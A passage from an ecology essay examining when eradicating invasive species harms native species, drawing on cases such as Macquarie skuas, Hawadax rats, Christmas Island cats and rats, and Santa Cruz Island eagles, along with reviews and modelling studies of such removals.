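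The rails declined again at first, then began to increase. The Invasive Spartina Project's *2025 California Ridgway's Rail Surveys* (2026) gives counts of 692 birds in 2020, 543 in 2024 and 630 in 2025 at the same sites. It reports the rise from 2024 to 2025 as 20 per cent, but its figures give 16 per cent. At a slightly different set of sites, the count rose from 633 in 2025 to 715 in 2026, according to the project's *Spring 2026 Update* (2026).

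The sites where removal restarted from 2018 give a more direct test. Rail numbers there fell by about 10 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 40 per cent in all, but the 2025 count was 31 per cent higher than the year before. In the Hayward area, on the eastern shore, numbers rose for the second year in a row, even though the hybrid had declined by more than 90 per cent. The project's biologists think rail numbers may have stabilised in what are now mostly native marshes.

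They may be right, but rails also increased in 2025 in parts of the bay with hardly any hybrid, so some of the rise probably reflects a good year for rails everywhere. The counts also don't correct for birds that surveyors missed. The longer-term trend is better than the fall before 2011 might suggest. Point Blue Conservation Science, a research organisation, separately estimated that the bay had roughly 200 more rails than in about 2009–11, according to Estuary News.

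The hardest part of the eradication is still to come. Only three sites in the 2025 survey had more than 0.45 rails per acre, the project's threshold for very high density, and all three had been off limits to treatment since 2011. Treatment restarted at one of them, Fan Marsh, in 2023, and the count there fell from 17 rails that year to 9 in 2025. Treatment at the other two will not start before 2027. Those two marshes and North Marsh, where full treatment began only after the 2025 survey, held 118 of the 630 rails, almost a fifth. The increase in the bay-wide count therefore includes many birds that still live in the hybrid.

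### Tamarisk and a beetle that nobody could recall

Managers could stop the spraying in San Francisco Bay, but there was no such control over the insects released to kill tamarisk, an invasive shrub. The endangered southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird, breeds in dense thickets beside rivers, and roughly a quarter of its known territories were in stands dominated by tamarisk. In 2001 the US Department of Agriculture began releasing Asian leaf beetles, which strip the shrub's foliage and can kill it after several years. The department meant to keep the beetles at least 200 miles from where flycatchers nested in tamarisk. Its scientists also expected the shorter summer days in the south to send the beetles into dormancy too early to survive.

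Both safeguards failed. Beetles from a 2006 release near St George, in south-western Utah, spread along the Virgin River, and by 2008 they were defoliating tamarisk where flycatchers nested. The beetles strip the leaves in summer, which exposes the eggs and chicks in the nests to heat and predators. Two conservation groups sued in 2009, and in 2010 the department ended its release programme in 13 states because of the danger to the bird's habitat. But the beetles were already breeding in the wild. They evolved to stay active under shorter days and continued to spread south.

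The flycatcher depends on tamarisk less than this history might suggest. It needs a dense thicket near water, and it nests readily in willow where willow still grows. Young willows can provide that cover within a few years if the river's flow allows them to survive. Managers who cut tamarisk by hand could wait until the willows had grown, but they can't control when the beetles defoliate it.

### Hawaiian plants and the birds that spread their seeds

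On the Hawaiian island of O'ahu, native plants depend on introduced birds to spread their seeds because the native birds that used to eat their fruit are gone. Vizentin-Bugoni and colleagues (2019), in *Structure, spatial dynamics, and stability of novel seed dispersal mutualistic networks in Hawai'i*, caught birds at seven sites and identified the seeds in their droppings to map which birds carried the seeds of which plants. Every link they found involved at least one introduced species, so no native bird was spreading the seeds of a native plant. Introduced birds such as the red-billed leiothrix and the Japanese white-eye spread them instead.

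The same introduced birds are a poor replacement for native ones. They also spread introduced plants, which compete with native plants in the forest. They are too small to swallow the largest native seeds, so plants that relied on bigger native birds may have no disperser. Some of the introduced birds carry avian malaria.

If managers removed these birds, the harm to native plants would probably take years to become visible, because a tree can live for decades without producing a successful seedling. The study doesn't show how large the harm would be, since a seed in a dropping may never become a plant, and some seeds grow where they fall. But the native dispersers on O'ahu are extinct or absent, so managers couldn't wait for them to recover and would have to sow seeds by hand or bring in another fruit-eating bird.

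### What makes dependence deep

A native species that depends on an invader is likely to suffer most from the invader's removal if the native species that once provided the same resource is gone and would return slowly, and if there is no substitute in the meantime. The clearest evidence comes from comparing sites within a single eradication.

On Macquarie, skuas with penguin colonies nearby recovered fastest. On the northern central plateau, where skuas had relied on rabbits and had little other food, the number of nests fell to 45 per cent of its former level and showed no significant recovery after seven years.

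The rails' recovery depends heavily on native plants. At North Creek Marsh, where the project planted native cordgrass that has since spread into large meadows, rail numbers tripled in five years to 27. Damon Marsh had little native vegetation left under the hybrid, and surveyors have found no rails there since 2021. Native plants can also return without much help. The Invasive Spartina Project's *Fall 2025 Update* (2025) reports that native gumplant, a flowering shrub, has spread again at Bunker Marsh since treatment began in 2018 and now provides habitat for rails.

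China is now removing smooth cordgrass, one of the parents of the San Francisco hybrid, from its coast. *The First Record of the Slaty‐Breasted Rail Lewinia striata* reports that wading birds have increased where the cordgrass was removed, but it also documents a native rail living in the cordgrass at Dafeng. One record can't show that the rail depends on the plant. But the aim there is bare mudflat, with no native plants to replace the cordgrass, so any marsh bird that has come to need dense cover will have to find it elsewhere.

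A species that came to depend on an invader may not return to the native species that once supported it, even when that native species recovers. South Africa eradicated cats from Marion Island, in the Indian Ocean, in 1991, and some of the burrowing petrels have since made a modest recovery. *Brown skuas coastward shift puzzles scientists* (Mbulaheni, 2026) reports that the brown skuas' inland territories fell by 31 per cent between the late 1980s and 2023, while coastal territories increased by 39 per cent. Scientists had expected more skuas to breed inland and hunt the petrels. Most skuas now nest around penguin colonies, although several of the penguin populations are declining. The researchers suggest that penguins may be easier to reach and that skuas tend to stay loyal to their breeding sites. The total number of territories rose from 878 to 983, so the skuas have managed without returning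 to the petrels. But Marion's skuas never suddenly lost a staple food, as Macquarie's did. If Macquarie's skuas are as slow to change, those on the plateau may stay scarce even after the petrels recover.

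## How often removal harms native species

The skuas on Macquarie Island and the petrels on Little Barrier Island are evidence that removing an invader can harm native animals, but two islands are too few to tell how often it happens. Two 2016 reviews that pooled results from many places seem to contradict each other. In one, about 75 native populations benefited for every one that suffered lasting harm. In the other, native species did slightly worse, on average, with one invader present than with two.

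One review covers birds, reptiles and other animals on islands where managers had eradicated a mammal, and the other consists largely of studies of introduced fish. Neither gives the probability that an eradication will do harm.

### 596 populations that benefited and eight that did not

Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to learn how native animals had responded to eradications. They limited the search to eight countries, which accounted for 724 of the 877 successful mammal eradications then on record. They treated each species on each island as one population, so a seabird species that returned to three islands counted three times.

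They found that 251 eradications on 181 islands had benefited 596 populations. Only eight populations, on six islands, had suffered lasting harm, and the team expected four of those to recover fully. Co-author Franck Courchamp had suspected in 2003 that further damage after removals might be widespread.

In 194 of the 596 benefits, a population already on the island grew or bred more successfully. In another 123, a species that had died out there came back unaided, and in 40 a species arrived for the first time. People released the other 239 populations, 40 per cent of the total, after the invaders had gone. Many of those animals could not have lived alongside rats or cats, so it is reasonable to count them as benefits. But their presence also depended on people bringing them there, and the team left out releases known to have failed. Without the released populations, the count is 357 benefits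 to eight harms.

Four of the species improved enough to move to a lower category of extinction risk on the international Red List, and no threatened species moved to a higher one. One of the four, Cook's petrel, had bred less successfully on Little Barrier after the cats were gone and before managers removed the rats. A species can therefore suffer for years after one eradication and still count as a success after another.

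### Why removing one of two invaders looked harmful

Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez (2016), in *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time*, asked whether native species fare better with one invasive vertebrate than with two. Their search returned 403 articles, and only eight met their criteria. Those eight studies provided 128 observations of native species' performance, such as growth and survival.

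The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *d*:

d = J × (mean with one invader − mean with two invaders) / standard deviation

*J* is a correction for small samples, and the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary within the groups. A negative value means that natives did worse with one invader than with two. For removed carnivores, the average was −0.13, with a margin of error of 0.03. If young native fish averaged 100 mm in length with a standard deviation of 10 mm, a value of −0.13 would make those living with one invader 1.3 mm shorter than those living with two. The average effect was larger for invasive mammals, at −0.25. For removed herbivores, the average was −0.06, based on only six observations and too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Natives did not do better on average after a removal in any category.

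Ballari and colleagues were surprised by this result and suggested that invaders reduce one another's numbers and impact. That alone would not explain it, because two invaders that hinder each other may still do more damage together than either would alone. As with cats on a seabird island, removing an invader hurts natives only if the invader had been preventing more damage than it caused.

That condition may hold for some pairs of competing fish but not for cats and rats. Of the 128 observations, 93 concern invasive fish and only 19 come from islands. Those 19 come from New Zealand's two main islands and from Cabrera, a small Spanish island where researchers studied how introduced herbivores affect an endangered plant. None of the eight studies followed a seabird colony after an eradication.

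The margins of error are also probably too narrow. Measurements from the same experiment share a site, animals and methods, so 128 observations from eight studies provide much less information than 128 separate experiments. Ballari and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with one randomly chosen measurement for each combination of removed invader and native species. The average hardly changed, but combinations from the same study still had a lot in common.

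The reviews therefore conflict less than they seem to. Ballari and colleagues offer some evidence that removing one of two invaders can backfire, mainly in fresh water, while Jones and colleagues offer evidence that native animals usually gain from mammal eradications on islands. Of the 134 islands with eradications where Jones and colleagues found that highly threatened animals breed, at least 49 still had one or more invasive mammals. The review did not compare natives on those 49 islands with natives on the 71 known to have no invasive vertebrates left. That comparison would come much closer to answering Ballari's question for islands.

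### Why eight in 604 is not the risk of harm

Eradication harmed eight of the 604 native populations that Jones and colleagues counted, or 1.3 per cent. They counted only populations with a recorded response and left out those that stayed the same, because researchers rarely publish such results and because a slow-breeding species may respond only years later. Including the unchanged populations would lower the percentage, so 1.3 per cent should not be read as the chance that an eradication harms a given native population.

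Other omissions probably make harm look rarer than it is. Of the 724 eradications in the eight countries, 251, about a third, have a recorded benefit, and nobody knows what happened to most native species after the rest. Even where someone had looked, only 22 studies, covering 63 species, documented specific responses, and very few of those gave figures for population size or breeding success.

Managers also tend to monitor the species they hope to save. Birds made up 69 per cent of the species that benefited, whereas the review covers only 35 invertebrate populations. Someone will probably notice if a seabird colony doubles, but a native beetle could disappear from the same island without anyone having counted it before or after the removal.

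Jones and colleagues left out plants because other researchers had reviewed them, so their count would not include the damage that rabbits did to Macquarie's tussock. Plant responses can also be hard to classify. After managers eradicated rats from Palmyra Atoll in the central Pacific, seedlings of both the native tree *Pisonia grandis* and the non-native coconut palm increased. *Invasive rat eradication strongly impacts plant recruitment on a tropical atoll* reports that the native seedlings were densest one month after the eradication and the coconut seedlings five years after it. Whether the forest gains or loses depends on which seedlings become trees, and it could take decades to find out.

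The review also set a stricter standard for harm than for benefit. It counted a population as harmed only if it had not recovered when researchers last checked, 3 to 17 years after the eradication. This sensibly excludes brief losses from poisoning, but the review had no similar test of whether benefits lasted.

A simple equation shows how much uneven recording could matter:

recorded harms / recorded benefits = (true harms / true benefits) × (share of harms recorded / share of benefits recorded)

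If researchers were ten times as likely to record a benefit as a harm, the true ratio would be about 80 harms to 596 benefits. Harm would be as common as benefit only if they were about 75 times as likely to record a benefit, or 45 times if the released populations are left out. A bias that large is hard to believe for birds, which people watch closely. The review is therefore strong evidence that lasting benefits to island birds are more common than lasting harm, though it can't give the rate of harm. It provides no evidence about plants and very little about invertebrates.

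A manager also needs to know the risk that removal will do lasting harm to at least one native population on the island, which can be much higher than the risk to any particular population. If each population had a 1 per cent chance of lasting harm, and the risks were independent, an island with 30 native populations would have a 26 per cent chance of lasting harm to at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰).

### Why the famous failures are not a sample either

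People who worry about removals often start with Macquarie Island, but that case can't show how often removals harm native species. Ecologists know it because the damage was spectacular and the island is a World Heritage site. Counting cases known for going wrong doesn't give a rate, because it leaves out the eradications that went well.

A list of known failures does not show how common failures are, because others may have gone unstudied. Suppose ecologists could name ten serious failures among the 1,081 lasting eradications that Spatz and colleagues counted. The failure rate would be about 1 per cent if those were the only ones, but about 30 per cent if there were 324 and researchers had studied only ten.

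Famous failures also tend to come from places with unusually good records. Bergstrom and Dowding could argue about Macquarie's rabbits only because someone had been counting them since 1974. On an island with no counts, a similar boom might be mistaken for a bad year or go unnoticed. A few well-known failures could therefore lead readers to either overestimate or underestimate how often removal harms native species.

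Cases are more useful when researchers measured the island both before and after the eradication, whatever the outcome. These cases are still too few and too varied to show how often removal harms native species, but they do show how long changes take and what ordinary monitoring misses.

### Hawadax: a cascade that reversed

*Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery* (Kurle, Zilliacus and colleagues, 2021) drew on a survey that Kurle had led in the Aleutians between 2002 and 2004. Her team could correctly classify 96 per cent of the rat-free islands and 83 per cent of the infested ones from the species on the rocks alone. Before rats were removed from Hawadax Island in Alaska, researchers could therefore predict that, if rats caused the difference, its shore would come to resemble a rat-free one, with fewer grazing invertebrates and more seaweed.

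The team photographed small plots on eight beaches in June 2008, a few months before helicopters spread the poison. They returned to all eight in 2013 and to seven in 2019, and counted birds along 16 beaches each time. By 2013 bird numbers had increased, but most of the shore community had not changed measurably. By 2019 snail density had fallen from about 360 to 31 per square metre, and fleshy seaweed cover had risen from 25.5 to 38 per cent. The earlier survey provided predictions for nine of the 13 groups of organisms, and seven of the nine changed as predicted. Barnacles and tunicates did not, perhaps because gulls and oystercatchers eat few barnacles and apparently no tunicates.

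The study had no untreated island surveyed in the same years, so changes in the ocean could have contributed. A severe marine heatwave began in the Gulf of Alaska in 2013, but it reduced seaweed at monitored sites farther east, whereas seaweed increased at Hawadax. The advance prediction also makes coincidence less likely, since several groups would have had to change in the expected direction for unrelated reasons.

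Monitoring that ended in 2013 would have missed most of the recovery along the shore. Harm that spreads through a food web could take just as long to appear, so a survey that finds no harm five years after an eradication is only partly reassuring. Daniel Simberloff, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that very few rat eradications had focused on marine effects (*De-Ratting Rat Island Brought Silent Ecosystem Back to Life*).

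The poison killed many birds at Hawadax. *Did the Rat Island restoration effort kill 41 bald eagles?*, published in Scientific American in 2009, reported that searchers had found 41 dead bald eagles and 186 dead glaucous-winged gulls. Only four breeding pairs of eagles had lived on the island the year before, though the Aleutians had about 2,500 eagles in all. Jones and colleagues put the final gull toll at 320 and attribute the deaths to the birds eating bait or rat carcasses.

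Jones and colleagues also report that gull numbers and nests increased at least tenfold within a year. In surveys by Kurle and colleagues, the recovery was slower. The number of gulls per kilometre of beach was 2.3 times its 2008 level in 2013 and 2.9 times that level in 2019, while active nests rose from five to 19. The gulls were still better off than they had been with the rats, but the difference between the two accounts matters to anyone using Hawadax to judge how fast a population recovers from poisoning.

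### Lord Howe Island

Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, is the largest permanently inhabited island where anyone has tried to eradicate all rodents. Managers laid poison for black rats and house mice in 2019. A check in 2023 showed that almost certainly none were left, according to the Lord Howe Island Board's *Final Report & Lessons Learned* (2025).

The clearest early result came from black-winged petrels, which nest in burrows. *Changing fortunes of the Black-winged Petrel* (O'Dwyer, Carlile and colleagues, 2022) reports that breeding success was as low as 2.5 per cent in 2017, when cameras showed that rats were a major cause of nest failure. It rose to 67 per cent in 2020 and was 50 per cent in 2021. Breeding success on Phillip Island, which has no rodents, was 47.5 per cent.

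The fall between 2020 and 2021 could be ordinary variation, but O'Dwyer and colleagues warned that the initial success might not last. The Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless rail found nowhere else, preys on the petrels and had also increased. Little shearwaters were competing with the petrels for burrows. The recovery of one native species can therefore limit that of another. But the petrels' rate of 50 per cent in 2021 was still far above the 2.5 per cent recorded when the island had rats.

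*Increases in invertebrate abundance and shifts in assemblage composition following Rodent Eradication*, also with O'Dwyer as first author, compares invertebrates sampled from the ground and tree trunks at 20 of the island's forest sites in 2016–17 and 2023–24. The catch rose 58 per cent, from 9,380 animals to 14,829, according to Nautilus' *When a Century-Long Rodent Invasion Ends*. Woodlice and cockroaches increased considerably, while beetle numbers did not change. Animals longer than 13 mm increased most, which fits the idea that rodents had been eating them, because rats are expected to prefer larger prey.

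A larger catch is not necessarily a gain for native species. The team sorted the animals only into broad groups such as beetles or woodlice, so the increase could include introduced species that the rodents had kept scarce, which would be another case of prey release. The University of Sydney's *Rodent eradication sparks insect boom on Lord Howe Island* (2026) says that some groups declined and that the researchers could not rule out effects of climate or changes in habitat. They plan to use genetic tests to find out which native and introduced species are increasing. Until then, it is not known whether any native invertebrate has been harmed.

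### Ilha do Meio

A Brazilian team accounted for outside influences by monitoring a second island. Ilha do Meio covers 18 hectares in the Fernando de Noronha archipelago. In *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population*, Micheletti, Mello and colleagues (2025) estimated that it had 540 black rats per hectare in August 2017, or about 9,700 in all. The estimate was rough, with a standard error of 195 per hectare, but even a much lower figure would exceed the previous records they cite. They put poison in bait stations and adjusted the amount and spacing as they learned more. By January 2018 they could find no rats, and cameras detected none in 2023.

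The researchers compared native animals on Ilha do Meio with those on Ilha Rata, 175 metres away, which still had rats. For each species, they subtracted the population growth rate on Ilha Rata from the rate on Ilha do Meio. Weather and breeding seasons affect both islands, so the subtraction should remove most of their influence.

Masked boobies, which are seabirds, increased both on Ilha do Meio and relative to Ilha Rata (P = 0.03). The evidence was less consistent for two animals found only in the archipelago. The Noronha skink, a lizard, increased clearly on Ilha do Meio, but its trend relative to Ilha Rata fell just short of significance (P = 0.06). The Noronha elaenia, a small songbird, had an uncertain trend on Ilha do Meio (P = 0.09) but a clearer one relative to Ilha Rata (P = 0.01). Land crabs did not change detectably, even though they ate some of the bait.

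The team followed most of the animals only during the campaign, which lasted less than a year. Boobies take several years to mature, so the extra birds were probably adults that had arrived or stayed on their nests. It is too early to know whether more chicks will survive to breed. The team also left three other seabird species out of the analysis because it could not reach their nests on Ilha Rata, and nobody monitored the spread of the poison into the surrounding environment.

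The studies of Hawadax, Lord Howe and Ilha do Meio report no clear case of lasting harm to a native species. But if half of all eradications caused such harm, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three picked at random caused none. These three were not picked at random, and on each island researchers measured only some of the species that could have declined.

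## Whether the damage can be foreseen and prevented

Managers have to decide on an eradication before surveys like those on Hawadax and Lord Howe can show its effects. Ecologists can usually work out which species might multiply and which might go short of food, but they are much worse at predicting how large the change will be. Managers can still reduce the danger by choosing which invader to remove first and how fast, and by having another measure ready in case the removal backfires.

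### Forecasts that use only plus and minus signs

On most islands nobody has measured how strongly the species affect one another. The ecologist Richard Levins proposed a method that works without those measurements, called loop analysis. The technique began in economics in the 1920s, according to *On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling*. An ecologist draws arrows between the species and marks each one plus if the first species increases the second, or minus if it reduces it. The ecologist then works out what happens to every species if something keeps reducing the numbers of one of them, as trapping does to cats. Ecologists call this a qualitative network model.

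Cats, rats and seabirds show how the method works and where it gets stuck. Suppose cats reduce birds with strength *b* and rats with strength *c*, rats reduce birds with strength *a*, and each species limits its own numbers with strength 1. Killing cats helps the birds directly, by *b*, and harms them through the extra rats, by *a* × *c*. The birds gain overall if:

b > a × c

Cats and rats also benefit from eating birds, but in this example that affects only the size of the result, not its direction.

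The signs alone can't show whether *b* is larger than *a* × *c*, so modellers repeatedly give the strengths random values and count how often each species increases. *Projecting Uncertainty in Ecosystem Persistence Under Climate Change*, a study of mangroves, used 1,000 sets of random values. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the birds increase in 75 per cent of the sets. That would be the chance of success on a real island only if the strengths there were equally likely to take any of those values, and nobody has a reason to think they are.

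Ben Raymond of the Australian Antarctic Division and colleagues, including Dana Bergstrom, published a model of this kind for Macquarie Island in early 2011, before the main baiting. They weren't sure which species affected which, so they combined the results of many possible food webs. The international Agreement on the Conservation of Albatrosses and Petrels (ACAP) reprinted their summary in *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011). The results strongly favoured removing rabbits, rats and mice together, because removing only one or two of them generally left native species suffering. The team predicted that tall tussock and seabirds would recover, but warned that mice might survive and that two non-native birds, redpolls and starlings, might multiply and affect the island's invertebrates and plants.

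Pyper reports in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* that mice survived in nearly half of the simulated joint eradications. Rats are thought to suppress mice on parts of Macquarie, so killing the rats would help any mice that escaped the bait. Raymond added that it is hard to reach every mouse, and that eradications on other islands had failed more often with mice than with rats.

Springer reports that the managers eradicated the mice too. One success neither confirms nor refutes a forecast that mice would survive about half the time. The tussock and many seabirds did recover, but that was easier to predict because people had already seen the vegetation grow back when the virus reduced the rabbits. The model was probably most useful as a list of things to watch, such as surviving mice and growing flocks of starlings. It could not have predicted that skua nest density would fall by about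 half, because its plus and minus signs don't give amounts.

Sometimes the method can't even predict whether a species will increase or decline. Han, Kristensen and colleagues (2020) applied it to cats and rats on Christmas Island in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, and the version with random strengths gave results too ambiguous to base advice on. They also tried a version that assigns no probabilities and looks for logical rules about which species can rise or fall together. It showed that controlling cats alone was risky for native species and that controlling rats as well would reduce the risk. They advised managers to concentrate rat control in the habitats of the native species they most wanted to protect. This helps managers decide where to work, but those with little money also need to know how many extra rats the birds can tolerate.

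### Why good counts may not be enough

Years of counts ought to make forecasts better. Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, tested this on some very simple ecosystems: 110 laboratory cultures, each with three to five species of single-celled animals. Another team had counted every species daily for 19 days. Botelho and her co-authors fitted a standard set of equations to the counts:

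(1/nᵢ) dnᵢ/dt = rᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼnⱼ + pᵢ

Here *nᵢ* is the number of individuals of species *i*, *rᵢ* is the species' own growth rate, and *aᵢⱼ* is the effect of each individual of species *j* on it. The last term, *pᵢ*, is the effect of anything managers do to the species, such as culling. Modeling a culture of three species requires estimating 15 values, including the starting numbers, and modeling one of five species requires estimating 35.

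For each culture, the researchers found 500 different sets of values that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated culling one species and checked whether the others would do better or worse than without the cull. They called a prediction clear if at least 85 per cent of the 500 sets gave the same direction. The prediction was unclear for 91 per cent of the simulated changes. They also fitted the equations to the first 18 days and used them to predict the last day. None of the 50 best sets for any culture came within 25 per cent of the true number for every species.

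The equations failed because many different food webs can produce the same counts. In fewer than 1 per cent of cases, the researchers could tell whether two species competed, helped each other or were predator and prey. The argument over Macquarie's rabbits has a similar cause, since the rabbit counts are consistent with either a large effect of cats or a large effect of the virus.

The test was harsh in one respect, because the researchers let the equations determine which species ate which, whereas an ecologist on an island already knows that cats eat rats. Botelho's team anticipated this objection and argued that models with fixed interaction signs are usually too ambiguous as well. Han found the same on Christmas Island with random interaction strengths.

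Woodstock and Harris (2025) objected in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* that the equations leave out important facts, such as that predators get full and prey hide. They pointed out that American fisheries managers already use reviewed ecosystem models, including one that helps set catch limits for forage fish in the Atlantic. Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025) replied in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* that they had tried a less linear version of the equations and a method that penalises overfitting, and neither had helped. They also narrowed their claim to the finding that a well-fitted model can fail, because one study could not show how often this happens.

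Both sides can be right about their own cases. A fisheries agency can use an imperfect model because it can revise the model and its catch limits as new data arrive, but an agency that has killed every cat on an island can't make a similar correction.

### A limit on rats instead of a forecast

On Christmas Island, researchers found a way to give advice without predicting how rats would respond to the removal of cats. Both cats and black rats have lived on the 135-square-kilometre island for more than a century. Managers began eradicating the cats in 2010, partly to protect the red-tailed tropicbird, a seabird that nests on the ground. But nobody knew how much the rat population would grow without cats, and clearing rats from a tropical island of that size seemed unrealistic.

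In *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*, Plein, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) asked instead how many cats and rats the tropicbirds could withstand. They divided the number of young birds from one season that survive to breed by the number of adults that die in that season. If the ratio is below 1, the population shrinks. Rats lower the ratio by eating eggs and chicks, and cats lower it by eating chicks and adults.

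The researchers had no counts of how many birds each predator killed, so they worked it out from how much food a predator needs:

prey killed per day = (predator's daily energy needs × that prey's share of its diet) ÷ energy in one prey animal

By their figures, an average cat needs about 1,880 kilojoules a day and an adult tropicbird contains about 7,630. Birds make up 38.2 per cent of a cat's diet. If half of that is adults and half is chicks, each cat kills about six adults and eight or nine chicks in a breeding season. A hundred rats eat roughly 15 eggs and 8 chicks. An adult is harder to replace than a chick, and after allowing for this, one cat does about as much harm as 83 rats.

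That calculation uses averages, many of them from elsewhere. The cat diet came from two islands in the Galápagos and the rat diet from Stewart Island in New Zealand. The researchers found no figure for how many eggs rats eat, so they assumed that rats eat twice as much egg as chick. To allow for such guesses, they gave most inputs without a known range a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average. They then repeated the calculation many times with random values for all the uncertain inputs and recorded the range of results.

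| Quantity | Middle estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Cats the tropicbirds can withstand if there are no rats | 21 | 2–82 |
| Rats they can withstand if there are no cats | 1,607 | 103–5,910 |
| Rats that do as much harm as one cat | 77 | 30–174 |

The paper gives 1,407 in one place where it elsewhere gives 1,607, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

The last row is the basis for the advice that managers should count rats as they remove cats. If they remove 50 cats and the island gains fewer than 1,500 rats (30 per cat), the tropicbirds are very likely to be better off. If it gains more than 8,700 (174 per cat), they are very likely to be worse off. A cautious manager would start controlling rats near the lower figure, before any loss of birds became visible. Plein and colleagues argue that rats are easier to count than tropicbirds, which nest on an island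 of dense rainforest and sharp cliffs.

The limit on the total number of rats is harder to use. One rat per hectare across Christmas Island would mean 13,500 rats, more than twice the top of the range, so the limit makes sense only for rats living close enough to the nests to eat tropicbirds. The comparison between cats and rats is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how many tropicbirds there are. It still depends on diets from other islands, and nobody has tested it against what happened to the birds.

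The model doesn't include the effect of cats on rats, although that effect is the reason for the concern. This is a strength, since it is the hardest part to measure. But the advice works only if someone keeps counting the rats and can reduce their numbers quickly, because they can multiply within months.

### Eagles before pigs on Santa Cruz Island

The order of removal mattered on Santa Cruz Island in California, where feral pigs indirectly endangered a small native fox. Golden eagles settled on the island because piglets were plentiful food, but they also killed foxes, which nearly died out in the mid-1990s. Managers had to remove both the pigs and the eagles, but could not do it all at once.

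According to an earlier model, removing the pigs first could be disastrous, because hungry eagles would turn to the remaining foxes. The managers therefore started with the eagles, which were hard to catch. A proposal to shoot them was so unpopular that nobody carried it out. Between 1999 and 2006 trappers removed 44 eagles, some with a net fired from a helicopter. Hunters killed the 5,036 pigs in about 15 months in 2005 and 2006.

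One pair of eagles escaped capture and nested on the island after the pigs were removed. Collins, Latta and Roemer (2009), in *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?*, compared prey remains in the pair's nests from before and after the removal. Foxes rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent of the food by weight, and native birds from 3.4 to 48.5 per cent. In June 2006 the nest held the remains of 13 foxes, some with radio collars.

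The percentages alone don't prove that the pair killed more foxes, because once piglets disappear from the eagles' diet, foxes make up a larger share of it even if the eagles catch no more than before. The 13 carcasses are better evidence. The island had about 264 foxes in 2006, so this one pair killed about 5 per cent of them. At least six pairs had nested there earlier. If six pairs had stayed and hunted in the same way, they would have killed 78 foxes, or about 30 per cent.

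Collins and his co-authors considered other explanations. Foxes had become more common since 2001, when there were about 137, so the eagles might have met more of them, but the pigs had outnumbered foxes by about 20 to 1 and vanished in little over a year. The pair might have moved into better hunting grounds after trappers removed its neighbours, but its old and new nests were in the same canyon. Foxes might have become less wary, but wild foxes were less active by day than before the eagles came.

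The result comes from only one nest in one season, and this pair had eaten more foxes than its neighbours even before the pigs were removed. It is still good evidence that eagles switch prey, especially since golden eagles in Idaho did the same when jackrabbits became scarce. The evidence that foxes would have died out if the pigs had been removed first is weaker, because nobody tried it. But the managers did not need to be sure of extinction to remove the eagles first, because doing so meant living with the pigs for a few more years, whereas a lost subspecies of fox could not have been replaced.

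As part of the plan, conservationists released 61 bald eagles on the island between 2002 and 2006, hoping they would keep golden eagles away. Bald eagles had died out there by 1960. But researchers later found bald eagle feathers beside dead foxes on neighbouring Santa Rosa Island and began to suspect that bald eagles were killing foxes too.

### Which predator New Zealand should remove first

New Zealand has a similar choice to make on a much larger scale. Cats, ferrets and stoats all kill native birds there, and the two larger predators may keep the smaller stoats scarce. Garvey, Glen and colleagues tested this on farmland in Hawke's Bay (*Niche partitioning in a guild of invasive mammalian predators*, 2022). They set 40 cameras at each of two sites 15 km apart, and trappers removed 17 cats and 18 ferrets from one site over three weeks. Cats then used 82 per cent less of that site, and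 ferrets 76 per cent less.

The cameras at the trapped site had recorded no stoats before the trapping. Six months later, stoats appeared at 14 per cent of the cameras and were the predator seen most often. Stoat sightings at the untouched site hardly changed. Stoats were also active almost entirely by day, when ferrets were inactive and cats least active. Native birds are active by day too, so stoats that avoid larger predators may eat more birds.

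Garvey and colleagues concluded that managers who can't remove all the predators at once should start with stoats. The experiment supports this only weakly. The cameras recorded stoats just 23 times in the study, and cats and ferrets were removed from only one site. The last survey was in late spring, when stoats might have been easier to see because they were hunting young birds, although the other site showed no clear sign of this effect.

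Removing stoats first also has risks, because stoats eat rabbits and rodents, which might increase without them. The national plan that Garvey's team describes aims to eradicate ship rats, stoats and possums by 2050. Cats were most common where there were rodents, so once the rats are gone, cats may turn to native birds, at least for a time.

Two sensible rules therefore conflict when managers have to decide whether to remove cats or rats first. One rule is to remove the smaller predator first, in this case the rats, so that it doesn't multiply when the larger one goes. The other is to remove a predator before its main prey, which would mean starting with the cats, so that they don't switch to native animals. Stoats are an easier case, because cats and ferrets eat mainly rabbits and rodents and would not go hungry if the stoats were removed.

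On islands where long-lived seabirds nest, it is usually better to remove the cats first, because they kill adult birds. Removing both invaders at once avoids having to choose, which is one reason the joint eradication on Macquarie was attractive.

### When fast removal causes a crash

Fast removal can also harm the species it is meant to help. *Modeling herbivore functional responses causing boom-bust dynamics following predator removal* (Haller-Bull and Bode, 2021) uses a model with only plants, a native animal that eats them and an introduced predator. If managers kill the predators quickly, the native animals can multiply until they eat the plants faster than the plants grow back, and then starve, even without rats or any other hidden pest.

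The equations are much like those that Botelho's team fitted, but some versions also allow for the time an animal spends finding and eating its food. Haller-Bull and Bode measured the crash as:

R = (original number − lowest number) ÷ original number

They measured the lasting benefit, *B*, as the final number minus the original number, again divided by the original number. Suppose 1,000 native animals increase to 3,000 after the predators are removed, crash to 400 and eventually settle at 1,500. Then *R* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.5. The population ends up larger, but while it is down to 400, a fire or a disease could wipe it out.

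In one of the simulated communities, control at an intensity below 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused no crash. Above that level, more intense control caused a deeper crash. The safe level differed between communities, so 0.38 is not a general guideline. Gentler control can prevent the crash, but the lasting benefit is often smaller.

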